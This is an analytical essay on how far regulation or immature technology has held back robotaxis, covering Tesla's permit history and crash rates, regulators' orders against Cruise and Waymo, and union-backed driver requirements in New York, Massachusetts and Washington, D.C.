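Until April 2026, California set no minimum distance for any stage, so a company could not be held back merely for having driven too few miles. Under the new rules, a low-speed vehicle needs 10,000 miles with a test driver before it can advance to the next stage, and an ordinary car needs 50,000. A heavy truck needs 500,000 miles with a driver, then another 500,000 without one before deployment, and a fifth of each total must be driven in California. The new rules still loosened the restrictions on trucks,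 because the earlier ones had banned autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds from the road.

The new minimum of 50,000 miles is small for a car company. Ten cars averaging 20 miles per hour for twelve hours a day would cover it in three weeks. Waymo logged more than 13 million test miles, according to Reuters, before it received permission to charge for driverless rides in 2023, which is 260 times the new minimum. By September 2025 it had driven 61.5 million miles under its deployment permit, about half of them with passengers aboard. The companies testing in the state drove more than 9 million miles in the latest reporting year, 4.2 million of them with no driver. That averages 250,000 miles for each of the 36 companies, though the real shares are very unequal.

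Such a threshold would not have delayed a company as far along as Waymo. It could delay a newcomer with a finished system, but only by weeks, plus the time the DMV took to review its application.

### Tesla's missing applications

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has repeatedly presented Tesla as waiting for California's approval. On an earnings call in October 2024 he said that the state had "quite a long regulatory approval process". He added, "I'd be shocked if we don't get approved next year," but said approval was not entirely in Tesla's control. In July 2025 he announced that the robotaxi service would reach the San Francisco Bay Area within two months.

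The next day, both state agencies said that Tesla had not applied for the permits it would need. Pakistan Today's *Tesla has not applied for California robotaxi permits, says regulators* (2025) reported that the DMV had received no application for driverless testing or deployment. The commission had received only a request for a charter permit, the kind that chauffeur companies hold.

Tesla made no further application to the DMV that year and still had only the basic permit in February 2026, a department spokesperson told Reuters. Tesla had driven 562 test miles in California, a distance the ten hypothetical test cars would cover in under three hours.

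Tesla started a chauffeur service in the Bay Area in July 2025. Employees drive the cars using the company's driver-assistance software. Tesla called it a robotaxi service, but the commission and Tesla's own notices to customers describe it as one with human drivers.

Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who found in 2013 that automated driving was probably legal, told Reuters that Tesla was implying "they are ready and regulators are not", when the reverse was true. He has advised the California DMV, so he is not a neutral judge of it. But the record supports him, because the DMV can't have delayed a permit application that Tesla hasn't sent.

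Tesla did object to the rules in written comments in 2025. It questioned why a company should have to test on Californian roads or cover a minimum distance, and it called the reporting of crashes and system failures "overly burdensome". The first complaint has some merit. If a company has already driven millions of miles in Texas, it and the DMV learn little about safety from another 50,000 in San Jose. But the minimum was only a proposal until April 2026. For eight years before that, Tesla could have asked to test without a driver regardless of how far it had already driven.

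Tesla may have expected a refusal, or may not have wanted the DMV to publish the company's failures. Neither explanation fits very well with Musk's statement to investors that he expected approval within the year.

Musk gave a different explanation in October 2025. Asked about new markets, he said Tesla was "paranoid about safety". He thought the company could probably release its cars there, but said it preferred not to take the risk. This was awkward to admit after he had promised far faster growth, although it also made the company sound responsible. His explanation is close to what people who blame technical immaturity have argued all along.

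### Where Tesla needed no such permit

Texas is a better place to judge Tesla's readiness, because the law there had not required a human in the car since 2017. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) says the company opened its Austin service in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a safety monitor in each. Tesla chose to use the monitors, and its figures for miles driven without them begin seven months later, on January 22, 2026.

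The month after the Austin launch, Musk predicted that Tesla's robotaxi service would reach half of the American population by the end of 2025. At the end of January 2026, Austin was still the only city where it ran as a robotaxi service (Carscoops, 2026). Tesla then named seven more cities where it planned to launch in the first half of the year: Dallas, Houston, Phoenix, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Las Vegas. By July 22, it was giving rides without a monitor in Dallas, Houston and the three Florida cities, which it had added that month, according to *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles* (Juurikas, 2026). It was still preparing to launch in Phoenix and Las Vegas.

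Florida and Arizona had both allowed driverless cars for years, so their laws don't account for the missed dates. But the dates in Florida slipped by only a few weeks, and a delay that short may simply mean that a company lacked depots or staff.

Tesla's driverless mileage grew quickly over the summer, from a small base. The company reported 380,000 miles without a monitor in late July and more than a million on September 3 (James 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Its paid rides had covered about 2.4 million miles by the end of June. The totals are not on quite the same basis, but a human still appears to have been aboard to supervise for most of the distance up to then.

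It is surprisingly hard to establish how many cars were running without one. In September Roy (2026), in *Musk pushes regulatory limits with Tesla’s Cybercab robotaxi service*, wrote that some of the Model Ys in Texas and Florida had human backup drivers, without giving a number. The published figures measure other things:

| Date (2026) | Figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| October 11 | More than 300 Cybercabs in service in Austin, by Tesla's count | How many ran on a given day |
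| October 26 | 34 cars covering Houston | How many had a monitor |
| November 17 | 1,507 Teslas on the Texas register of driverless vehicles, against 1,321 Waymos | Whether they had begun to carry passengers |
| November 29 | 1,107 Cybercabs on the register, of which riders had seen 518 | Whether the rest were idle or just unseen |

The Austin figure comes from EcoPortal's *Tesla supera los 300 Cybercabs en Austin* (2026), and the Houston figure from Lambert's *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (2026). The first register count comes from IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), and the later count and the sightings come from Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026). The Cybercab figures are the most useful, since a car with no steering wheel can't have a backup driver. They suggest Tesla had several hundred driverless cars working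 in Texas by late autumn. There is no comparable figure for Florida.

In late October, Tesla served Houston, one of the largest cities in the country, with 34 cars. Texas does not limit fleet size and Tesla mass-produces the Model Y, so neither the law nor a shortage of vehicles kept the number down. The software is the most likely explanation, though the cost of depots and remote staff could have contributed.

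### The crash record and Tesla's reply

Tesla reported 14 crashes in Austin to NHTSA in roughly the first eight months. Fortune (2026) estimated that the fleet had driven about 800,000 miles by then, which gives a rate of 17.5 crashes per million miles. That is more than four times the 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in Waymo's cities. The comparison makes Tesla look worse than it should, because the federal reports include minor bumps that few people would report to the police. But it also leaves out any crashes that the safety monitors riding in the cars may have prevented.

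The Cybercab crashed eight times in its first two months, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Four of those crashes happened in driverless service at about five miles per hour or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two that injured someone happened in faster tests with a test driver. So the crashes show little about how the Cybercab performs with passengers at normal speeds.

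Roy reported in September that former employees who had trained Tesla's software told Reuters it still struggled with basic manoeuvres. In the same article, Smith said no public information suggested Tesla was anywhere near being able to safely run a car without controls across a wide range of conditions. But Tesla then expanded, and by November it was running its Model Ys in Dallas around the clock with nobody in the driver's seat.

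In July Tesla's head of AI defended its record, saying that its cars had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The company has also said that its Full Self-Driving software is up to ten times safer than human drivers and that the Austin service has had no fatal accident.

None of this is strong evidence yet. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so they would average 1.4 over 380,000 miles. Because injury crashes happen at random, a fleet exactly as safe as those drivers would have had about a 24 percent chance (e^(−1.4)) of having none. Deaths are too rare for a robotaxi service of Tesla's size to expect one. And if the tenfold claim rests on customers' cars, their safety record benefits from owners catching the cars' mistakes.

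Tesla's first safety report, published on October 22, said its fleet had covered 3.1 million miles without injuring anyone, where human drivers would have had nine injury crashes, according to a machine-written brief, DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026). Luck is a very poor explanation for that difference, but the total includes miles in California, where every car has a driver who may have prevented crashes. Tesla would make a much better case by publishing the injury figures for its driverless miles alone, which it already counts separately. Dallas had 608,130 of them by October 18, according to IT之家.

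### Ten cars or five thousand in Nevada

Reports give two figures for Tesla's Nevada fleet because the interim order of July limited it to ten cars and, 24 days later, the commissioners approved 5,000. Popa reported the limit of ten on August 19, the day before that approval.

Besides its numerical limits, the interim order required "appropriate human supervision", which Tesla had already dropped in parts of Austin, and barred pick-ups at or near the main airport. Zoox was running about 50 cars in the city at the time. From the record up to August 19, one would reasonably have concluded that Nevada was holding Tesla back.

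Later events suggest that regulation was not what kept Tesla out of Las Vegas. The commissioners approved Tesla and Waymo at the same meeting, under the same kind of conditions, and Waymo opened in the city 25 days later. Tesla was not serving Las Vegas on November 19, three months after the vote, according to the list in Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. Phoenix was also missing from the list.

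Tesla may still have been waiting for staff to finish their checks and issue its permit, after which it would have 120 days to begin operating, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry. But Waymo got through the same checks in under four weeks. Tesla had also told investors in January that it would launch in Las Vegas in the first half of the year, yet it didn't file its application until June 5, 25 days before that half ended.

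California's permit requirement may now be holding Tesla back, though it wasn't when Musk first complained about it in 2024. Kothari attributes Tesla's concentration in Texas and Florida to their lighter rules, which let it add cars and widen its service areas faster. Tesla has hundreds of Cybercabs in Texas and already has customers in the Bay Area, so it would probably put some driverless cars in San Francisco if California adopted Texas law tomorrow. To meet California's requirement, Tesla would have to do a few weeks of test driving and wait an unknown time for two agencies. In mid-November 2026, its Bay Area cars still had drivers.

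## When a regulator stops a service after a failure

An order against a running service can take its cars off the road in a day, whereas a permit requirement has little effect on a company that never applies. The four orders that come up repeatedly in the dispute are Arizona's against Uber in 2018 and California's against Pony.ai, Cruise and Waymo. Critics of regulation say officials took away cars that mostly worked, while people who blame the technology say the cars failed. Both can be true of the same order, so it matters what the company would have done without the order.

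### Uber and Pony.ai

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a safety driver, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up too late. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then roughly 350 feet away, enough room to stop from 43 miles per hour. But the software kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to a bicycle to something else. Each time it discarded the path she had followed, so it never predicted that she would cross in front of the car. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

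Uber halted its tests in every city the next day. Governor Ducey, who had courted the company, suspended its testing in Arizona on March 26, when the tests had already stopped. The order could still have prevented Uber from resuming them later. But even in Pennsylvania, where no such order applied, Uber did not put self-driving cars back on public roads until December, and then only with two employees in each car. The Arizona order did not cover Waymo, which kept running cars with nobody at the wheel in the neighbouring suburbs.

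Pony.ai gives the critics a better example. One of its cars crashed in October 2021 after rounding errors in the software. Nobody was injured, but the California DMV quickly took away the company's permit. Pony.ai corrected the code immediately. According to the California State Assembly, NHTSA investigated, accepted the correction as sufficient, and did not require the three affected cars to leave the road permanently. The DMV did not reinstate the company until late 2022, and then required a safety driver.

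Once federal investigators had accepted the repair, this fault posed little danger, and Pony.ai would probably have resumed driverless testing sooner if the DMV had let it. But part of the wait was due to a problem with its safety drivers. The company lost its permit a second time, apparently because it had let people with driving violations test the cars. The public lost little from the wait, since Pony.ai was testing in California and not selling driverless rides there.

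### Cruise

The order against Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, did end a public service. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to charge for rides around the clock in San Francisco. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV's rules gave it no penalty milder than closing the whole service, which it did not want to do, so it got Cruise to agree to halve its fleet.

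On October 2 a human driver struck a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The software had misclassified the crash as a side collision, and Cruise had programmed its cars to clear the lane after side collisions. Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump but dangerous with a person under the car. A human driver who had just hit someone would very likely have stayed where they were.

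Cruise and the DMV then disagreed about what the company had disclosed. The DMV said that Cruise had shown it a video that ended at the first stop, and that the DMV had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. A law firm that investigated for the company concluded that staff had meant to show all of it, that a poor internet connection had probably interfered with the playback, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. Even on that account, officials probably left the meeting without knowing about the dragging, which was the most important fact about the crash.

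The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing on October 24. Cruise had kept its cars running for the three weeks since the crash, so the order stopped a service the company intended to continue. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars in all its other cities. In November it recalled 950 of them to change how they respond to a collision.

Cruise never regained permission to run without a human driver in California. Texas and Arizona had not suspended it, but it never reopened a driverless service there either. Its cars returned to those states in 2024 with people at the wheel. Late that year, General Motors said it would stop funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it. It blamed the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market, and kept the technology for Super Cruise, its driver-assistance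 system.

The California order was therefore what stopped Cruise's driverless service on October 24, 2023, but lifting it a few months later would probably not have restored the service. Critics can still argue that the order started Cruise's collapse. Cruise's chief executive resigned within a month, and General Motors might have been more patient with a subsidiary that still had customers in San Francisco. But the DMV was reacting both to the dragging and to Cruise's failure to report it on the first day. It had responded to the failures in August by asking for a smaller fleet, and it might have settled for something similar in October if Cruise had told it about the dragging immediately.

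### Waymo's freeway rides

Waymo restricted its own freeway driving twice in 2026 before California did. The spring dates below come from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the autumn dates come from reports of Waymo's November recall and the DMV's order.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, six times in all | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its procedures |
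| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo updated all its driverless cars | Freeway driving began to resume on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more entries into closed lanes | Waymo updated the software on November 6 |
| November 6 | A car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles in San Francisco | An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down |
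| November 9 | Three more cars entered closed lanes | The DMV's order took effect on November 11 |

Waymo gave June 25 as the date of the summer restart, but Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return on July 29. The company may have been counting trips without public passengers.

In the May incident, some cars did not recognise the construction zone. In other cases, the software gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards and chose a coned-off lane instead. Waymo's repair ranked construction zones above those hazards, made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one, and let remote assistance staff do more once a car had entered. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a couple whose taxi accelerated through a construction zone that month while police pursued it.

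Waymo said the spring restriction was voluntary, in a statement carried by Quartz (2026), and that it had notified state and federal regulators after limiting its own freeway driving. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesman referred to "prior restrictions" after the May incident but did not specify who had imposed them. Waymo's recall filing mentions only a decision its own safety committee made one day after the seven cars drove through the cones.

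Waymo was slower to stop in November than in May. According to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three of its cars entered the closure near Burlingame on November 5, and the next day another tried to get past the Highway Patrol's traffic break, in a video that circulated widely. Waymo responded to the closed-lane incidents with a software update and apparently kept its freeway service going. Three more cars then drove into a coned-off closure on November 9, so the update had clearly not been enough. Waymo might have stopped on its own that week, as it had in May, but the DMV acted first.

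The order covers driverless tests as well as passenger rides, so Waymo can test on Californian freeways only with a specialist in the car. To have the restriction lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV will review the evidence and keep the restriction if it finds the problem remains. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV has given no timeline. The DMV also hasn't announced how low the failure rate must be.

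A numerical standard would be hard to meet quickly. Waymo listed 11 entries into closed lanes in the 40 days to November 9, or 0.275 a day. If the entries were independent, the same fleet would have to drive for 11 days without one to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate had fallen at all, since e^(−0.275 × 11) is about 0.05. Showing that it had fallen by 90 percent would take about 109 days without an entry. The wait would be longer in practice, because test cars with specialists on board presumably cover much less distance than the full service did, and several of the entries happened together. Waymo can run hundreds of trials a week with staged closures on a test track, but only for layouts its engineers have thought of.

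A clean record may not show that the problem is fixed either. The entries in the November recall begin on October 1, about nine weeks after the press reported the return to freeways. If there were no failures in between, Waymo's cars had already gone much longer than 11 days without one before the problem came back.

Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, all of its freeway markets outside California, although no regulator there had ordered it to. Waymo said it wanted to evaluate its performance, and Rivers reported that it still had no finished repair at the end of November. If California had lifted its order then, Waymo would probably not have resumed driverless freeway rides there while withholding them in Phoenix. The order was most likely the obstacle for a few days in November, and after that the obstacle was the cars' reliability. The order could become the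 obstacle again if Waymo finishes the repair and the DMV takes months to review it.

Another possible explanation for the national pause is that Waymo kept its cars off freeways in other states to protect its reputation with California's regulator. The two were negotiating, and a closed-lane incident in Phoenix would have damaged Waymo's case. But this explanation only makes sense if Waymo thought another incident was likely.

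### From suspension to smaller limits

When a company broke California's 2018 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke its permit. The rules of April 28, 2026 let it impose narrower limits. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. The DMV can also shorten a service's hours or require a test driver or support staff in the car. A company can ask it to lift a limit by submitting data on how it has dealt with the failure.

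Local emergency officials gained an even smaller power, to temporarily close an area to driverless cars during an emergency. Once notified, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. In the Cruise cases of August 2023, this power might have kept cars away from emergency crews without interrupting service elsewhere.

The kind of limit matters as much as its size. Halving a fleet roughly halves the number of mistakes it makes, but each car remains as likely as before to make one. Cruise had agreed to halve its fleet about six weeks before one of its cars dragged the pedestrian. A freeway ban keeps the cars out of the situation that the software handles badly. That kind of limit is possible only when the failure is confined to certain roads, speeds or hours. Waymo's problem with school buses occurs on ordinary streets, so a freeway ban doesn't prevent it, though the DMV could in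 principle keep the cars off the road while children travel to and from school.

Waymo's stop in November was far smaller than Cruise's. Waymo kept its street service in California. A full suspension would have ended service in San Francisco, Los Angeles and San Diego over a problem on freeways.

The new powers are less certain to reduce the total amount of service lost. Before 2026 the DMV had taken action against only two manufacturers, Pony.ai and Cruise. Officials may tolerate many failures before closing an entire service, but a limited order is easier to issue. The DMV used one against Waymo less than seven months after the rules took effect. This is only one case, and Waymo had far more cars making far more trips than Cruise ever did. But if officials now act on failures they would once have let pass, stops will become smaller but more frequent.

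A small restriction might also last longer than a full shutdown. When a whole service closes, its passengers complain and the company runs out of money, so everyone has a reason to settle the matter. A freeway ban mostly makes trips slower, so the DMV is under less pressure to lift it, and the rules leave it to the company to make the case for lifting it. A deadline for the DMV to answer would reduce this risk without obliging it to accept a bad repair.

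Cruise would probably have lost its permits under the new rules too. The DMV can supervise a restricted service only if it trusts the information the company provides, and after the dispute over the video it had little reason to trust Cruise. The 2026 rules add grounds for action in such cases, including a company's failure to respond to a preliminary request for information.

### Do regulators overreact?

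Critics can point out that the DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard" although its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and nobody was hurt when they entered closed lanes that autumn. Waymo reports 93 percent fewer pedestrian crashes that cause an injury, according to Sataua, and these are the crashes most relevant to people working on foot. Human drivers also crash into construction zones, and no official responds by closing the state's freeways to them. But a robotaxi in the wrong lane makes national news, and an official who ignored the video would have looked negligent if a worker had died the next week.

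On this view, the order may even cause injuries. Some passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway will instead drive themselves or hire someone who drives worse than a Waymo does. A regulator that looks only at the mistakes of driverless cars does not count the crashes that result.

The argument is stronger for streets than for freeways, because Waymo's human benchmark does not cover freeways. The absence of injuries also does not show that the entries were safe for road workers, who did not choose to share their workplace with robotaxis. If each closed-lane entry had a one in ten chance of leading to a collision, there would still be a 31 percent chance of 11 entries without one (0.9^11 = 0.31).

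Public visibility is also only a partial explanation for the order. The traffic-break video may have hastened it, and the DMV's spokesman told KQED that the incident had contributed. But the formal reason was the repeated entries into construction zones, which had continued after Waymo's corrective measures. The order covered only the kind of road where those entries had happened, though the DMV had the power to do much more, which suggests that it wasn't simply panicking over the video.

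The best reply to the overreaction argument is that the cars in a driverless fleet share software, so when one Waymo misreads a row of cones, thousands of others may do the same. In its recall filing on the spring incidents, Waymo estimated that every car covered had the defect. The June and November recalls list 24 cases of cars entering closed lanes, and 15 of them happened on three days. A rare failure can therefore hurt several people before anyone can respond.

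Bryan Reimer of MIT, whom Fortune interviewed about the ban, goes further and thinks matching human drivers is only a starting point. "If you're going to expand, it's gotta be magnitudes safer," he said. He may be right about what the public will accept, but this standard is too strict for regulators, because it would keep cars off the road even if they injured half as many people as the drivers they replace. A regulator can be strict about a known fault that keeps recurring without demanding a huge improvement in every kind of driving.

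Shared software can also be repaired faster than human drivers can be retrained. In June, Waymo updated all its driverless cars in 13 days. This speed is a good reason to keep stops short after a first failure, and an argument against the year that Pony.ai waited. It is a weaker reason in Waymo's case, because the June repair for closed lanes and the November 6 update both failed. The school-bus repair of late 2025 may have failed too. A regulator therefore has good reason to want independent evidence that the third closed-lane repair works before workers have to rely on it.

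## Laws that keep a car out however well it drives

Waymo can get its driverless cars back onto California freeways by showing that they recognise closed lanes. That would not get them into New York City, because New York State requires a person in the car who is ready to take over. A few other American rules also apply however well the vehicle drives. Until April 2026 California barred self-driving trucks because of their weight, and a federal standard requires a foot brake even in a car with no driver.

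These rules are the best evidence that regulation has held driverless vehicles back, since a company can't satisfy them by improving its crash record. But a ban prevents rides only once some company has a car that could provide them.

### New York

To test a self-driving car in New York City, a company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and then another from the city, which costs $5,000 a year, according to the city transportation department's page *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City*. Even with both permits, the company must have an operator in the car under state law. Waymo received its first permit in August 2025 and ran eight cars in Downtown Brooklyn and in Manhattan south of 112th Street, with a trained specialist at the wheel of each.

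Both permits expired on March 31, 2026, according to THE CITY's *Waymo’s Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire* (2026). Waymo had reported no collisions, but the cars can't have driven very far. If the eight cars averaged 10 miles per hour for ten hours a day, they covered about 24,000 miles a month, or 170,000 in seven months. Human drivers in Waymo's other cities would average 0.7 police-reported crashes over that distance, so they would have had about an even chance of having none. At that pace, the cars would have needed five and a half years to cover the 1.6 million crash-free miles required by Kalra and Paddock's easiest test for reported crashes.

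Accounts differ on how the tests ended. The transport workers' union TWU told its members that the city had declined to renew the permits. THE CITY reported only that the permits had expired and that Waymo hoped legislators would renew the state's permit in the budget. The city requires the state permit first, so it could not have restarted the tests alone. But a spokesperson had made the city's attitude clear by saying that any policy on the cars would "center workers and their well-being".

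Governor Kathy Hochul's budget proposal of January 2026 would have let municipalities outside New York City opt into robotaxi pilots, with the state setting the terms and each company paying a $1 million fee, according to Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026). She withdrew it on February 19, before either chamber of the legislature had published its response to the budget. In a statement carried by Reuters' *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal* (2026), her spokesperson said, without mentioning safety, that "the support was not there to advance this proposal".

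The withdrawal probably kept few cars off the road in 2026, because the proposal would have opened Buffalo, Rochester and Syracuse, and Waymo had not yet run a public service through a long, snowy winter like theirs. Supporters had a reasonable case for the longer term. A business group in the Syracuse area argued that robotaxis could serve places too spread out for good public transport. Disability advocates also questioned the governor's decision.

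The proposal would have kept New York City's requirement for a human driver, which matters far more. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) calls the city the country's largest and most lucrative ride-hailing market and attributes Waymo's absence to politics rather than technology. Politics is certainly a sufficient reason, since the law would keep out even a perfect car, but it is harder to establish whether Waymo's actual car could have coped with driving there.

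Waymo told THE CITY that its New York tests had "strong foundational similarities" with its work in San Francisco, but it declined to share any findings. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a much smaller safety advantage for Waymo in San Francisco than in Phoenix, so the comparison is only partly reassuring. Sam Schwartz, a former New York traffic commissioner, expects his city to be harder than anywhere else in the country because of its aggressive pedestrians, large elderly population and e-bikes travelling at 30 miles per hour. He wants truly independent studies before any car drives there without a human. The institute's study partly meets that demand, but it doesn't cover New York.

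Waymo evidently regards the law as the obstacle. It spent $1.1 million lobbying New York State officials in the first half of 2026, according to *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (Jefferson, 2026). By September 2025 it had spent more than $3 million on city and state lobbying, yet a 2021 bill to remove the requirement for a human driver has never advanced. This spending is better evidence that Waymo wants the law changed than that its cars can drive themselves in Manhattan, because a company may lobby for years before its product is ready.

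### Massachusetts and Washington, D.C.

Governor Maura Healey's administration planned to let companies like Waymo operate in Massachusetts but dropped the plan before most people knew about it. Eric Paley, her economic development secretary, wanted the change and discussed it with union leaders in April and May 2026. They rejected it because they feared it would eliminate union jobs and that driverless vehicles would spread to trucking and public transport (Bennett, 2026, *Maura Healey drops driverless-car plan after labor pushback*). Healey's economic development bill went ahead without the provision, and neither chamber added it.

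The Boston Globe reported the episode on November 30. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) relays the Globe's account and gives much of the credit to the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 drivers and is the first union of its kind in the country. Mark Fagan of Harvard told the Globe that unions are a large voting bloc, and that policymakers find it hard to set a direction before they know the full effect on society.

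The barrier to driverless cars is less clear in Massachusetts than in New York. A bill backed by the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck and delivery drivers, would require a safety driver in every self-driving vehicle, while a rival bill would permit robotaxis. In July 2025, the day after a hearing on Waymo, the Boston councillor Erin Murphy announced an ordinance requiring a human safety operator in the car, which was still a proposal in early 2026. The risk that either safety-driver requirement might pass could deter a company from leasing depots in Boston almost as much as a ban would.

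No company was clearly ready to operate in Boston anyway. When Lee described the hearing, Waymo had not announced plans to launch there and had done only some mapping and preliminary testing with safety drivers. Its cars also had no record of carrying the public in snow.

Washington, D.C., is a more convincing example of a law keeping out a car that works. The District requires a human operator behind the wheel, and its winters are milder than Boston's. In March 2025, Waymo announced that it would open a driverless service there in 2026. It opened in ten other cities between August 2025 and September 2026, so its plan for Washington was probably realistic.

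In May 2026, Charles Allen, who chairs the District council's transportation committee, introduced a bill to permit driverless service. After a ten-hour hearing with more than 80 witnesses, he published a much more cautious version in November. It would have limited each company to 200 cars and the whole city to 800, and only a new law could have raised those limits. It would also have given app drivers the right to organise, and treated a company's application as approved if the transportation department missed its deadline. In *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, an analysis for the policy group Innovation Majority Institute, Rogers (2026) considers it the most comprehensive framework any American city or state has proposed.

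*Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (Bash, 2026) reports that Allen's own committee voted down the bill on November 12. Rogers thought paid service was unlikely before 2028 even if the bill passed, so the vote probably did not reduce rides in 2026 or 2027. The bill would first have needed funding in an approved budget, the mayor's signature and a 30-day review by Congress. The transportation department would then have had 225 days to open commercial applications, and each applicant would have needed at least 90 days and 75,000 miles of driverless testing in the District. Waymo could not open in Washington in 2026 because an older rule required a human operator.

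### Jobs, safety and who decides

Opponents of driverless cars in these places cite both jobs and safety. As the cars improve, the safety objection weakens but the jobs objection gets stronger, because a car that never needs a driver replaces more drivers than one that sometimes does.

Many of the politicians put jobs first. The Boston councillor Enrique Pepén told Waymo that his main concern was the loss of jobs and livelihoods. In Washington, Janeese Lewis George, then the presumptive next mayor, wrote in October that the city faced a jobs crisis and that "rushing the legalization of autonomous vehicles is irresponsible", according to *JLG*, a local blog post by Prince Of Petworth (2026). Sayers (2026) reports in *New York City Is Keeping Waymo Off Its Streets For Now* that the city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has said he will weigh taxi drivers' interests when deciding on rules.

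Other opponents argue mainly from safety. John Samuelsen, president of the transport workers' union, said that Waymo's cars had blocked emergency crews, endangered children at school buses and stopped working during San Francisco's power cut, and that all of these problems would be worse in New York. Drivers' unions in Cambridge, Massachusetts, warned of both economic and safety risks when they testified in October (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*). The failures Samuelsen listed are real, and he said only that the cars were "not ready for prime time", which leaves open that they might be one day.

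But some unions have asked for rules that no improvement in the technology could satisfy. In 2025 a Teamsters representative told legislators in Washington State that "a human operator should remain in all AVs regardless of the automation level". That bill did not get out of committee. Lee concludes that compromise cannot satisfy such opponents, because they want to prevent deployment rather than make it safe. His example is from San Francisco, where in 2023 a retired Teamster appealed against a 44-space parking garage that Waymo wanted to build on its own land, because he feared the company might one day use the site for automated deliveries. Waymo said the garage was for its employees' cars. The city's supervisors had almost no power over Waymo's driverless cars, so they used their power over its parking and unanimously rejected the garage.

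The drivers also have a serious case. New York City licenses close to 180,000 of them. App drivers are generally independent contractors, and federal labour law does not usually allow contractors to bargain collectively. Factory workers with a union can negotiate over retraining or severance pay when their employer buys new machines, but most app drivers have nobody to negotiate with and have to ask politicians for help. A legislature can reasonably decide that a slower transition is worth some lost rides.

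Allen's bill offered drivers a little compensation. It would have charged a fee of 7.5 cents a mile for each robotaxi, which would have raised $3 million a year if all 800 cars drove 50,000 miles each. At most a quarter of that, $750,000, would have gone to retraining displaced drivers. That is enough for 75 people at $10,000 each, but 800 cars working long hours could replace well over a thousand drivers. A higher fee could have paid for more retraining, and it would have been fairer than a ban to passengers and to people who would avoid injury if cars were safer. But Allen had already halved the fee from 15 cents to keep the cost of entry down.

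Cities also object to decisions being made before they are consulted. One Boston councillor complained that Waymo had mapped the streets without first consulting residents. Bhairavi Desai, who leads the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, argues that if the cars arrive before the rules, the companies will shape the rules. San Francisco's experience gives her some support, since its officials could do little except petition the state when cars obstructed fire crews. The usual reply, which the transport writer Andrew Miller makes forcefully, is that states should decide this rather than cities.

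Some of the opposition has ties to industry. The Independent Drivers Guild, which welcomed Hochul's withdrawal and supports a statewide ban on robotaxis, receives support from Uber. Uber's own interests are mixed, because it competes with Waymo for passengers in some cities and offers self-driving rides with other companies elsewhere.

### Heavy trucks in California

California's rules of April 2018 allowed driverless cars but barred self-driving vehicles over 10,000 pounds from public roads. The ban applied even to tests with a safety driver and lasted until April 28, 2026. Texas had opened its roads to driverless vehicles in September 2017 without a weight limit, so its experience suggests what California missed.

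For most of that time, it missed very little. Aurora, which Chris Urmson co-founded after leaving Google's car project, announced on May 1, 2025 that it had begun delivering freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody driving. No company had run a regular driverless freight service on public highways before then, although Texas had allowed it for more than seven and a half years. Later that month, at the truck manufacturer's request, Aurora put an observer in the driver's seat who wasn't there to drive.

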